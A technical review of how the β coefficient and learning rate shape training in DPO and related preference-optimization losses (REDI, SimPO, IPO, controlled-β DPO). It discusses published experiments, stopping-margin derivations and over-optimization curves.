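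Ren and Sutherland also tested the mechanism by changing the SFT stage. They trained Qwen1.5-1.8B on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected responses were no longer unlikely when DPO began, and kept the DPO settings the same. Other responses then lost probability more slowly during DPO than they did with normal SFT. Before DPO, the altered model won only 47% of comparisons with the normal one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% as judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% as judged by Claude 3 Haiku. This supports the idea that rejected responses do most harm when they are already unlikely, although the altered model had also seen twice as many examples in SFT.

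*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) similarly argues that pushing down the probability of rejected responses is fundamental to preference learning, and that problems start when those responses are already extremely unlikely. Pushing them down further then teaches the model little about the preference but still moves probability between other tokens.

### Three DPO runs on mathematics

In *Harnessing Negative Signals*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, β and the strength of the push on rejected responses. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, at a learning rate of 5e-5 on about 78,000 correct solutions from a stronger model. The preference stage then ran for one epoch on about 53,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. This took about 1,660 steps with a batch size of 32. The solutions contain long chains of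 reasoning, with up to 19,000 tokens each.

Their first experiment compared three runs of plain DPO. The table gives the peak accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems:

| β | Learning rate | Peak accuracy | Course of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1e-6 | 80.9% | Collapsed after its peak |
| 0.01 | 1e-7 | 80.3% | Stable |
| 0.1 | 1e-8 | 78.3% | Stable |

Xu and colleagues chose the learning rates so that all three runs started with a similar "gradient step size". They concluded that a larger β makes training more stable but limits accuracy.

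This conclusion depends on which quantity Xu and colleagues matched across runs. They define gradient step size as the norm of the parameter update, but the product of β and the learning rate is 1e-9 in every row. Keeping that product constant equalizes the first updates under SGD. But they used AdamW, which cancels the factor of β in the gradient, so the first updates should have differed by about as much as the learning rates, which differ by a factor of 100 between the first run and the last. If the plotted step sizes were similar, they were probably the learning rate times the gradient norm.

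Their runs with SimPO, the preference loss without a reference model, support the same conclusion. One run used β = 2 and a learning rate of 5e-7, and the other used β = 10 and 3e-7. Xu and colleagues found a larger initial update in the run with β = 10. That would be true of the learning rate times the gradient, but under AdamW the lower learning rate should have made that run's first updates smaller. The run with β = 10 collapsed later. They attribute the delay to β, but the lower learning rate could explain it just as well.

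The β = 0.1 run may therefore have been stable because its parameters barely changed. The learning rate rose linearly for the first tenth of the steps and then fell linearly to zero, so AdamW could move a parameter by roughly 0.0008 at most in the run at 1e-6, but by only 0.000008 in the β = 0.1 run, which used 1e-8. That run's low peak of 78.3% fits this explanation, since it is close to the 76.7% that the SFT checkpoint scored in a separate evaluation. The listed settings also include β = 0.1 at 1e-6, which would separate the effect of β from that of the learning rate, but the published comparison omits that run.

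Xu and colleagues tried learning rates of 1e-7, 2e-7, 5e-7 and 1e-6 with both β = 0.001 and β = 0.01. The best rate was 2e-7 in both cases. Under SGD, one would expect the best rates to differ by about a factor of ten, as the β values do, so this is further evidence that matching the product of β and the learning rate was the wrong way to compare runs under AdamW. The SFT rate was 250 times higher than 2e-7, which puts this model near the extreme end of the published recipes.

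With the learning rate tuned, accuracy peaked at 82.3% for β = 0.001 and 81.2% for β = 0.01. That is better evidence that a larger β limits accuracy, but the difference is small, and each figure is the best of many checkpoints. The β = 0.001 model scored 81.3% in the final evaluation, which used more attempts per problem and different software.

### Turning down the rejected term

Xu and colleagues then removed β altogether. Write L⁺ for the chosen response's average log-probability per token and L⁻ for the rejected one's. Their loss, called REDI (reinforcement distillation), is

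loss = −L⁺ + α · L⁻

With α = 1, the two responses have equal weight. With α = 0, the loss is ordinary SFT on the correct solutions. It has no reference model and no brake, so the push on a pair never weakens because its margin has grown. These are the runs from the same SFT checkpoint:

| α | Learning rate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1e-6 | Learned fast, peaked at about 80.8%, then collapsed |
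| 1 | 2e-7 | Best checkpoint 81.7% |
| 1 | 1e-7 | No collapse, but a lower peak than at 2e-7 |
| 0.8 | 1e-6 | Learned fast, no collapse, best checkpoint 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 1e-6 | Peaked at about 79.8% |
| 0.5 | 2e-6 | No collapse, slightly higher peak than at 1e-6 |
| 0.2 | 1e-6 | Stayed near the SFT checkpoint's score |

The two runs of 81.7% come from the final evaluation, and the other scores come from evaluations during training.

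The comparison between α = 1 and α = 0.8 at 1e-6 is the best evidence here that the rejected term limits the step size. With the same model, data, optimizer and learning rate, cutting the rejected response's weight by only a fifth prevented the collapse. Under AdamW, this cut mainly changed the direction of the steps, so shorter steps are an unlikely explanation. The run with α = 0.5 stayed stable at twice the learning rate, which is also consistent with the rejected term being the limit.

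The result doesn't show that the push down is harmful in itself, however. The loss with α = 0.8 is the same as

0.8 · (−L⁺ + L⁻) + 0.2 · (−L⁺)

or four parts of the equal-weight loss and one part of SFT on the chosen response. Turning down the rejected term and adding some SFT are therefore the same change. It matters because much of the gradient is common to both responses. With equal weights, the common part largely cancels, and small differences decide whether ordinary mathematical text becomes more or less likely. With α = 0.8, a fifth of the common part remains as a steady push upwards.

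The SFT stage gives a rougher comparison. The same model learned from correct solutions at a learning rate of 5e-5 and kept improving for about five epochs. When the loss also included an equally weighted rejected response, the model collapsed at 1e-6, a fiftieth of that rate. Some of this gap must have other causes, because SFT started from the base model and used batches four times as large.

The REDI runs also don't show whether collapse comes from the size of each step or from the total distance the weights move. By about step 250, a run at 1e-6 has moved farther than a run at 2e-7 with the same schedule can move under AdamW in a whole epoch. The run at 2e-7 might also have collapsed if it had lasted several epochs. One could test this by continuing it until it had moved as far as the run at 1e-6, but none of the published runs does this.

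The loss with α = 0.8 also lets the rejected log-probability fall indefinitely, so the successful run shows only that the model didn't collapse during one epoch with a decaying learning rate. Each setting seems to have had only one run, so a different random seed might also shift the point of collapse.

In the α = 0.8 run, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities still fell steadily. On a small sample of training prompts, tokens that were likely before the run tended to gain probability or lose little, while unlikely ones lost more, as expected from squeezing (correlation 0.46). But this did not clearly reduce the range of problems the model could solve. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose on four of five benchmarks and fell on the fifth.

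Reducing the weight on the rejected term clearly allowed a learning rate five times higher, but the advantage in accuracy was modest. Averaged over five benchmarks, REDI with α = 0.8 scored 48.3, compared with 47.7 for equal weights at a lower learning rate and 47.2 for the best DPO run. The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.4, so the gain over equal weights could be noise.

### The argument in *3D-Properties*

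In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) derive DPO's instability from its formula. The three Ds are a drastic drop in the probability of rejected responses, a degradation of training into mere suppression, and a dispersion of probability to responses outside the dataset. Like Feng and colleagues, they differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses instead of their log-probabilities. When β is below 1 and the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the slope of the loss with respect to that probability grows without limit, while the slope with respect to the chosen response's probability shrinks to zero.

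The algebra is correct, but measuring the slope against probability rather than log-probability exaggerates the imbalance. Suppose that β = 0.1 and the rejected response becomes a million times less likely while the chosen one stays the same. The slope with respect to the rejected probability grows about 400,000-fold, but the slope with respect to its log-probability falls by 60%, as it does for the chosen response. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues similarly find that the gradients from the two responses are on the same scale for individual tokens. They suggest that the imbalance still matters over a whole sequence, but don't derive how.

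They also contrast DPO with reward models, whose gradients for the two rewards are equal and opposite. DPO's gradients for the two log-probabilities are equal and opposite too, so this property doesn't distinguish the methods. A better explanation is that a reward model can lower one response's score without having to give probability to another. In their experiment with the same data and a 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model, the reward model's accuracy at picking the chosen response rose more smoothly than DPO's.

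The experiments in *3D-Properties* do not depend on the faulty argument about slopes. In the first experiment, a small network learned to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts. During DPO, the chosen responses became more likely, then less likely, while responses outside the dataset gained probability. The problem was mildest when the chosen and rejected responses both started with a probability of 0.12, and worse when either started at 0.02. This agrees with the squeezing analysis, but the network trained for 500 epochs, and Yan and colleagues describe the experiment as a simulation that amplifies the effect.

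They then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics, with chosen and rejected responses from different sources. The 33B model wrote its own responses for the on-policy conditions, and these served for the 13B model as well. The table gives the percentage of answers that received full marks from GPT-4:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B | 33B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO | – | 32.2 | 44.5 |
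| Baichuan2 33B | Baichuan2 33B | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Dataset solution | Baichuan2 33B | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Baichuan2 33B | Another model | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Dataset solution | Another model | 26.8 | 46.6 |

For the 13B model, scores fell below the starting point only when the rejected responses came from another model, as the squeezing effect would predict. The 33B model doesn't follow this pattern. Its second-best result came from pairs in which neither response came from the model itself, so the likelihood of the rejected response can't be the only factor.

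In a test on writing poems, Yan and colleagues also used separate values of β for the chosen and rejected responses. They kept the chosen response's β at 0.1 and gradually lowered the rejected response's. This helped until the lower value reached about 0.08, after which further reductions didn't help consistently. The ratio of those two values, 0.8, also worked best in REDI, but the tasks and losses are so different that this may well be a coincidence.

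### What the push down is good for

The weak results with α = 0.2 suggest that pushing rejected responses down does some good as well as harm, so the remedy isn't simply to drop them and return to SFT. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* examines in more detail what the push contributes. It collects the finished model's responses to new prompts, then goes back to earlier checkpoints and tests whether a small training step would make those responses more likely. Because gradients add up, it can test this separately for the two halves of the DPO loss, one that raises the probability of chosen responses and one that lowers the probability of rejected ones.

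In a DPO run with Pythia 2.8B on UltraFeedback, the chosen half moved the model towards its final responses to new prompts from the same dataset, while the rejected half had no clear effect of that kind. On prompts from a different dataset about helpfulness, the chosen half at first moved the model towards its final responses and the rejected half moved it away, but the two swapped roles later in training. Qwen3 1.7B showed a similar change.

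The rejected half may therefore help DPO generalize beyond its training prompts. These measurements alone can't establish that, because the finished model's responses aren't necessarily good. But the researchers also removed the rejected half early in training, while it was moving the model away from its final responses, and the win rate fell. Removing the chosen half late in training lowered the win rate too. Each half apparently limited the other's effect, which would be useful even when it wasn't moving the model towards its final responses.

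The analysis of the squeezing effect describes a single step that pushes down a single response, so it can't by itself predict the result of thousands of steps with both halves of the loss active. In a separate experiment on making a model forget data, where the loss only pushed responses down, that push steadily moved the model towards the responses it ended up giving. In DPO, the same push had different effects at different stages of training.

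The researchers then tried shifting weight from the chosen half to the rejected half during training. This raised the average win rate over standard DPO on three models, with three seeds each. The result fits poorly with the earlier test, because the schedule can begin with no push on rejected responses, which is the change that had lowered the win rate. The length of that first phase may matter, and so may the extra weight the schedule gives to the chosen half.

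In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model usually writes the responses it learns from, so the responses that training pushes down were fairly likely to begin with. *EAPO* (2026), on reinforcement learning for open-ended questions, reports that a larger weight on bad responses did more to prevent collapse, here meaning a loss of variety in the model's output. This fits the four-token example, where pushing down the most likely token spread probability to the others. A weight of 5 produced the highest reward, but also large fluctuations late in training.

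The same trade-off appears when the responses come from a source other than the model being trained. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) analyses this case for REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that raises or lowers each response's log-probability in proportion to its reward. Adding a large enough constant to every reward that none is negative guarantees stable training, but it also removes the push against bad responses and may reduce performance.

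## What does beta change during training?

Hugging Face describes β in two ways that seem to conflict. According to its DPO documentation, a higher β means less deviation from the reference model, but β also "controls the strength of the preference signal". A stronger signal should move the model further, and the company's SmolLM3 playbook associates high values with a closer fit to the preference data.

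Both descriptions have a basis in the gradient. The DPO loss weights each pair's gradient by βσ(−βΔ), where Δ is the pair's margin. The β in front multiplies the whole gradient, and the β inside the logistic function sets how soon the weight shrinks as the margin grows. The weight falls to half its starting value when βΔ reaches 1.1, which takes a margin of 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 110 nats at β = 0.01.

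| Margin Δ in nats | Weight, β = 0.001 | Weight, β = 0.01 | Weight, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0048 | 0.027 |
| 30 | 0.0005 | 0.0043 | 0.0047 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.000005 |

At the start of training, the gradient weight on each preference pair is ten times as large at β = 0.1 as at β = 0.01. The two weights are nearly equal once the log-ratio margin reaches 30 nats, and by 100 nats the weight at β = 0.1 is close to zero. Whether a higher β moves the model more or less therefore depends on how large the margin grows during the run, and on whether the optimizer takes larger steps when the gradient is larger.

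### Where a run stalls

Kruzhilov combined the two effects in a simple model of where training ends. Suppose that a pair stops moving once its weight drops below a small threshold τ. This threshold stands for everything that ends progress in practice, including the noise from random batches, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. The pair then stalls at the margin where

βσ(−βΔ) = τ

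Since σ(−βΔ) equals 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), this means exp(βΔ) = β/τ − 1, and taking logarithms gives the stopping margin:

Δ\* = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

The weight starts at β/2 and only falls as the margin grows. If β is 2τ or less, the weight is at or below the threshold from the first step, and the formula predicts that the model never starts learning. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Just above it, the stopping margin rises steeply with β, then peaks and declines once the factor 1/β shrinks faster than the logarithm grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives log v = 1 + 1/v, where v = β/τ − 1. The solution is v ≈ 3.59, so the peak is at β ≈ 4.6τ.

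With τ = 0.0006, the dead zone ends at β = 0.0012, and the predicted margin peaks at 464 nats when β is about 0.0028. The formula predicts no movement at β = 0.001, a margin of 424 nats at 0.002, 275 nats at 0.01 and 51 nats at 0.1. Doubling β from 0.001 to 0.002 therefore raises the predicted margin from zero to nearly its maximum.

### The sweep on HelpSteer3

Kruzhilov tested this on HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's dataset of human preferences. The runs trained Qwen3 4B with LoRA on about 36,000 pairs for six epochs, using SGD with a learning rate of 2e-4 and a batch size of 24. SGD's steps scale with the size of the gradient, so the multiplying effect of β appears directly in the step size.

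At the start of training, the gradients were almost proportional to β, as the theory predicts. The average gradient size per parameter was 4.1e-6 at β = 0.0005, 8.4e-6 at 0.001 and 1.6e-5 at 0.002. After dividing by β, the values agreed to within about 2% up to β = 0.01.

The table compares the stopping margins for τ = 0.0006 with the margins the runs reached on held-out pairs. Kruzhilov used the trained model's responses to 256 prompts to estimate the KL divergence.

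| β | Predicted stopping margin | Measured mean margin | KL per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.0015 | 270 | 73 | 0.61 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The measured margins and the KL divergence both rise and then fall as β increases, so a smaller β does not always let the model drift further in these runs. The mean measured margins are much lower than the predicted ones because the formula gives a ceiling for a single training pair, while the measurements average over pairs the model never trained on. But the formula predicts the shape of this trend well. It gives nearly the same margin for β = 0.0015 and β = 0.01, and the measured margins are also close, at 73 and 75 nats.

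The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Kruzhilov estimated τ from the peak of the same sweep. A second estimate, from the shape of the whole curve, gave a similar value of 0.00064, but it used the same runs and also fitted the curve's height. Nobody has yet predicted where a sweep would peak before running it.

The model moved even in the dead zone, ending further from the reference model at β = 0.001 than at β = 0.02. A shortage of steps explains the dead zone better than a threshold does. Under SGD, each step raises the average margin by roughly η · (β/2) · G², where G is the norm of the gradient of the average margin. G was about 250 at the start, and the learning rates of all 9,078 steps add up to 0.91. This gives a total rise of 28 nats for β = 0.001 and 14 nats for β = 0.0005, compared with measured values of 28 and 16. The match is partly luck, because G changes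 during training, but it suggests that these runs were moving slowly and would have gone further with more steps.

The position of the peak is therefore specific to this training setup. In Kruzhilov's derivation, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate, so doubling the learning rate should halve the β at which the model moves furthest and double the largest margin it can reach.

Runs with similar average margins can also drift from the reference by different amounts. The runs at β = 0.001 and β = 0.04 reached mean margins of 28 and 29 nats, but their KL divergences from the reference were 0.35 and 0.13 nats per token. The median margin was lower at β = 0.001 (18 nats, compared with 24 at β = 0.04), but the top 5% of pairs had margins above 177 nats, compared with 106. With a small β, a pair's gradient barely shrinks once the model separates the pair well, so a minority of pairs can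 keep pushing the model away from the reference.

Kruzhilov's models all had at most 4 billion parameters and were trained with LoRA. Most of the detailed results come from runs with SGD, which few people use for language models. The runs also moved the models very far from the reference model. A KL divergence of 0.83 nats per token adds up to 166 nats over a 200-token response.

### Beta under AdamW

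AdamW cancels constant factors in the gradient, so the β in front of the weight affects step length only when β is tiny. For Qwen3 4B, Kruzhilov estimated that β has to fall to about 6e-6 before the first steps become a tenth shorter.

Runs on UltraFeedback are consistent with this. With AdamW at a learning rate of 5e-7, the model stayed close to the reference when β was 1e-6 or lower, and the training loss stayed near its starting value. The model clearly learned at β = 0.001, which was inside the dead zone in the SGD sweep. Switching to AdamW moved the dead zone down by roughly a factor of a thousand, far below any β in the published recipes. A larger ε in Adam would move it back up. If ε is raised from 1e-8 to 1e-6, as some people do for numerical stability, the first steps are already a tenth shorter at β ≈ 0.0006.

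AdamW does not cancel the β inside the logistic function. If the step length no longer depends on the β that multiplies the gradient, a pair stalls when σ(−βΔ) falls below some threshold. The margin at which it stalls is a constant divided by β, with no dead zone or peak, so a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. In HelpSteer3 runs with Adam, the models trained with β at or near zero did move more aggressively than the one at β = 0.015. Kruzhilov did not run a dense sweep with Adam over the usual range of 0.01 to 0.5, so the prediction for that range rests mostly on the formula.

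For nearly everyone who trains with AdamW, the advice that a higher β means less deviation is correct. A higher β does strengthen the preference signal in the gradient, but AdamW removes most of that increase before it reaches the weights. β should therefore hardly affect the first steps of a run. Two AdamW runs with β = 0.01 and β = 0.1 should stay close until their margins reach several nats and the gradient at β = 0.1 starts to shrink.

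### Equal losses, different models

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin only through their product, so doubling β halves the margin needed to reach a given loss. For example, a loss of 0.313 requires a margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 but only 50 nats at β = 0.02.

Kruzhilov trained two sets of Qwen3 4B models on UltraFeedback with SGD for six epochs. The product of β and the learning rate was the same in both sets. The table gives averages over four seeds. AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

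| | β = 0.01, learning rate 1e-3 | β = 0.02, learning rate 5e-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 48.6% | 62.4% |
| IFEval, strict, per prompt | 78.2% | 79.8% |

The two models have nearly identical validation losses, but one is three times as far from the reference in KL and has a win rate 14 percentage points lower. The judge, Qwen2.5 14B, was fairly small. The model closer to the reference also scored higher on IFEval, which needs no judge, but by a much smaller margin. Because the models differ in both β and learning rate, the gap in quality can't be attributed to β alone.

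When the product of β and learning rate is the same in both runs, their margins Δ grow at about the same speed at first. This makes βΔ larger at β = 0.02 and the loss lower (0.566 against 0.573 halfway through the first epoch). The gradient at β = 0.02 then shrinks sooner, while the other run's margin keeps growing until its βΔ catches up and the loss curves meet. From the end of the first epoch onward, the losses stayed within 0.005 of each other.

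A similar comparison on HelpSteer3, with β = 0.05 and β = 0.1, gave losses within 0.003 of each other but a tenfold difference in KL. The match was less close on HH-RLHF, a noisier dataset from Anthropic, where validation losses differed by up to 0.03. The match also depends on using SGD. Xu and colleagues matched the same product in their mathematics runs but used AdamW, with which matching the product does not equalize the steps.

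Choosing β by validation loss can therefore pick the wrong model. Among the HelpSteer3 runs with Adam, the model trained at β = 0.015 had the lowest standard loss, but it had learned the least when Kruzhilov measured every model with β fixed at 1. A flat loss curve can also mislead. In the SGD run at β = 0.001, the model had drifted by 0.35 nats per token, yet its mean margin of 28 nats corresponds to a loss of about 0.68, barely below the starting value of 0.693.

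Hugging Face's trainer logs the average margin as "rewards/margins", already multiplied by β. Dividing it by β gives the margin in nats, which is comparable across runs. KL divergence takes more work to compute because the trained model has to generate responses first, but it also measures drift on text outside the preference pairs.

### A loss that separates the two roles

Kruzhilov proposes a small change to the formula that gives β only one job. Dividing the DPO loss by β removes the multiplier from the gradient, and subtracting a constant makes the loss start at zero:

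loss = (1/β) · log[(1 + exp(−βΔ))/2]

Kruzhilov calls this the centered softplus loss, after an existing function of the same shape. Its weight on the margin is σ(−βΔ), which starts at 1/2 for every β. β then determines only how soon the weight fades. Dividing a loss by a positive constant and subtracting another doesn't change which model minimizes it, so the best model for a given β is the same as under DPO.

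Under SGD, training with the new loss and a learning rate multiplied by β should exactly reproduce an ordinary DPO run. Kruzhilov checked this with eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3. The length-controlled win rates were 54.7% for DPO and 55.5% for the new loss, a difference well within the noise. The standard losses had been indistinguishable in the UltraFeedback comparison, but in a three-epoch version of it, the new loss ended training at −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02.

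With AdamW and an ordinary β, removing the factor of β from the gradient should make the training log easier to read without changing the model, because AdamW already divides that factor out. However, at β = 0.1 the gradient norm becomes ten times larger, so a clipping limit that rarely mattered before may start to clip most gradients unless it grows by the same factor.

As β approaches zero, the new loss approaches −Δ/2. In this limit, the loss keeps pushing the margin up with the same strength however large it gets, so only the optimizer and the length of the run limit how far the model moves. In Kruzhilov's experiments, this version was less stable than any run with a positive β.

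### Quality rises, then falls

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied how distance from the reference model relates to output quality. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using seven values of β and three losses. The losses were DPO; IPO, which aims for a fixed margin and penalizes overshooting it; and SLiC, which stops increasing the margin once it is large enough. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

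As the KL divergence from the reference model increased, the win rate for all three losses first rose and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimization. In RLHF, the usual explanation is that the model learns to exploit errors in the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, but a model trained with it also gets worse when training moves it too far from the reference model.

β largely determined where on this curve a run ended. Runs with a small β, which imposes a weak constraint, mostly produced their best summaries after a quarter of the epoch. After that, their KL divergence kept growing and their win rate declined. The 1B model reached much higher KL values than the larger models under the same settings and began to deteriorate almost immediately. With IPO, the 6.9B model showed little or no decline.

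Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on reward models:

win rate ≈ d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. It had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well. The hump itself is thus better established than its exact shape.

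All these runs used RMSProp at the same learning rate, 5e-7. RMSProp divides out the gradient's scale much as Adam does, so it makes sense that KL varied with β in the usual direction, without the dead zone of the SGD sweep. The experiment can't show whether a lower learning rate would have prevented the decline at small β. The good results early in the epoch suggest a lower rate might have helped, since stopping early also limits how far the parameters move.

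The decline was hard to predict from training statistics. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly was clearly related to the win rate. So the loss is a poor guide to quality even when β stays the same.

A high β isn't a complete safeguard either. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well a response's length predicts the change in its log-probability relative to the reference model. Length was a better predictor in runs with a tight KL budget, which corresponds to a high β, and it was a better predictor in the 1B model than in the larger ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features of the preference data, such as the tendency for longer answers to be preferred.

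More preference data should allow a model to move further before its quality declines, but perhaps not by much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on how much reward a model can gain. The limit grows with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. By this rule, ten times as many comparisons raise the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 nats per response. The rule closely fit the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and explicit reward models, but nobody has tested it on DPO.

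### How the pull fades under AdamW

*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) examined how the pull fades in more ordinary DPO runs. It trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback for one epoch with AdamW, a learning rate of 5e-7 and a batch size of 128. In these runs, the factor σ(−βΔ), which the paper calls the learning signal, fell faster when β was larger.

Changing only β made a large difference in quality. The SFT checkpoint had a length-controlled win rate of 6.8% on AlpacaEval 2. DPO raised it to 19.2% at β = 0.01, but only to 8.7% at the common value of 0.1. At β = 0.8, the win rate was 6.6%, slightly below the checkpoint's.

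This seems to contradict Kruzhilov's comparison, where the model with the higher β did better, and the SmolLM3 sweep, where values below 0.1 did harm. The hump in quality could explain the difference. Qu and colleagues started with a base model that had been through one round of SFT and had a low score, so it had much to gain from moving. Kruzhilov's Qwen3 4B was a finished chat model, trained for six epochs with steps that took it far from its starting point. If the two models were on opposite sides of the peak, lowering β would help Qu's model and hurt Kruzhilov's. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because there are no KL measurements for the Llama runs.

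The result also doesn't show that β = 0.1 is a bad choice in general. One epoch at this batch size is about 480 steps. Zephyr was trained with the same dataset, learning rate and β = 0.1, but for three epochs at a batch size of 32, which is about 12 times as many steps. A higher learning rate or a longer run might have improved the results for the larger values of β, but Qu and colleagues kept both fixed.

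The "learning signal" is only one factor in the gradient, so the gradient can grow while the signal shrinks. In the DPO run at β = 0.01, the signal fell from 0.5 to about 0.34, but the average gradient norm tripled, from 30 in the first 83 steps to 90 in the rest. The gradient of the margin must have grown more than enough to offset the weaker signal. Kruzhilov's logs contain a similar, smaller increase.

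### Adjusting beta during the run

Qu and colleagues' method, learning-signal-controlled DPO, changes β during training to stop the signal from fading. It starts once the signal has dropped to a set level, between 0.40 and 0.45. From then on, it compares βm, where m is the average margin of the current batch, with a target z and updates β at every step:

β ← β · exp[−γ(βm − z)]

The constant γ sets how fast β adjusts. With β = 0.01, m = 60, z = 0.4 and γ = 0.1, the product βm is 0.6, which is 0.2 above the target, so β shrinks by 2% to 0.0098. If the margin stayed at 60 nats, β would settle at 0.4/60 ≈ 0.0067 and the signal at σ(−0.4) ≈ 0.40. The adjustment is stable if γz is less than 2. For z = 0.4, the limit is γ = 5. In the experiments, the signal fluctuated strongly at γ = 5 and missed its target at γ = 8.

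The table gives length-controlled win rates for Llama 3 8B. The last column includes an extra correction. It totals the signal a run lost early on compared with the run that started at β = 0.01, then raises the target for the remaining steps to make up the difference.

| Starting β | DPO | Controlled β | Controlled β with correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 22.7 | – |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 19.6 | 21.5 |
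| 0.1 | 8.7 | 19.1 | 21.1 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 15.3 | 20.4 |
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 19.7 |

Controlling β raised the score from every starting value and reduced the gap between the best and worst start from 12.6 to 7.5 points. The correction narrowed the gap further, to 3 points. It has limited practical use because it requires a finished run from the best starting value, but it is more valuable as a test of the explanation. The result suggests that the runs with a large β did badly mainly because their pull had faded before the model had learned much.

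The feedback seems to matter in addition to the lower β. Schedules that moved β between the same two endpoints along a fixed curve scored 19.1 to 20.3, compared with 22.7 for the controlled run. That gap is probably real, but with standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points per score, it is small enough that repeated runs would help confirm it.

The gain over plain DPO is less certain than it appears, because each model's headline score comes from the target that did better for that model on the same benchmark. That target was 0.40 for Llama and 0.35 for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 scored 22.1 at 0.35 but 18.9 at 0.40, compared with 17.2 for DPO. AlpacaEval 2 may also be a generous test. Qu and colleagues re-scored a set of published Llama 3 8B models on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and every preference-tuned model, including the DPO model, did worse than the SFT checkpoint.

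The method also replaces one sensitive setting, β, with another, the target. For Llama, lowering the target from 0.40 to 0.30 cut the win rate from 22.7% to 14.7%, and at 0.20 it was 4.3%, below that of the SFT checkpoint. A low target forces β down as the margins grow, so the loss approaches the β = 0 version, which gives pairs the model already separates well as much weight as the rest.

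## Are other preference losses less sensitive?

Some alternatives to DPO tolerate a wider range of settings, but all of them still need tuning. SimPO drops the reference model, so it depends more on a low learning rate, and it adds a second coefficient. IPO gives the margin a fixed target, but that target still has to be chosen. The case for lower sensitivity is strongest for length-normalized DPO, although part of its advantage comes from which values of β researchers compared.

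### What each loss changes

In the formulas below, L⁺ and L⁻ are the average per-token log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and L₀⁺ and L₀⁻ are the same averages under the reference model.

| Loss | Formula | Reference model | Averages over tokens | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | −log σ(βΔ) | Yes | No | None |
| Length-normalized DPO | −log σ(β[(L⁺ − L₀⁺) − (L⁻ − L₀⁻)]) | Yes | Yes | None |
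| SimPO | −log σ(β(L⁺ − L⁻) − γ) | No | Yes | A lead of more than γ/β nats per token |
| IPO | (Δ − 1/(2τ))² | Yes | No | A margin of exactly 1/(2τ) nats |

Length-normalized DPO changes only the averaging, which keeps the margin from growing with the length of the responses.

SimPO also removes the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argued in *SimPO* that DPO trains the wrong quantity, because it rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, while generation depends on how likely the response is now. Of the training pairs that their DPO model ranked correctly by DPO's own measure, almost half still had a higher average log-probability for the rejected response. SimPO therefore compares L⁺ and L⁻ directly and requires the chosen response to lead by a target margin, γ. With their settings for Llama 3 8B Instruct (β = 2.5 and γ = 1.4), the loss treats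 a lead of γ/β = 0.56 nats per token as a tie. For two 500-token responses, that is a total lead of 280 nats, including any lead that existed before training. In DPO with β = 0.1, a pair loses most of its gradient weight once its margin has grown by 20 nats.

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* that length-normalized DPO resembles SimPO with a separate target margin for each pair. The margin depends on how much the reference model already favors the chosen response over the rejected one.

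IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the logistic function with a squared error. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents it as a remedy for DPO's overfitting when preferences are deterministic, as they are when each pair has a single label. With τ = 0.1, the target margin is 5 nats. If a large step takes it to 12, the gradient reverses and pulls it back toward 5, which DPO's gradient never does. But the loss still depends only on Δ, so it can't correct a step that lowers both log-probabilities by the same amount.

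KTO trains on single responses labeled good or bad, and compares each one's gain in log-probability with an estimate of how far the model has moved overall from the reference model. APO-zero raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's separately, each relative to the reference model.

### Why the beta scales differ

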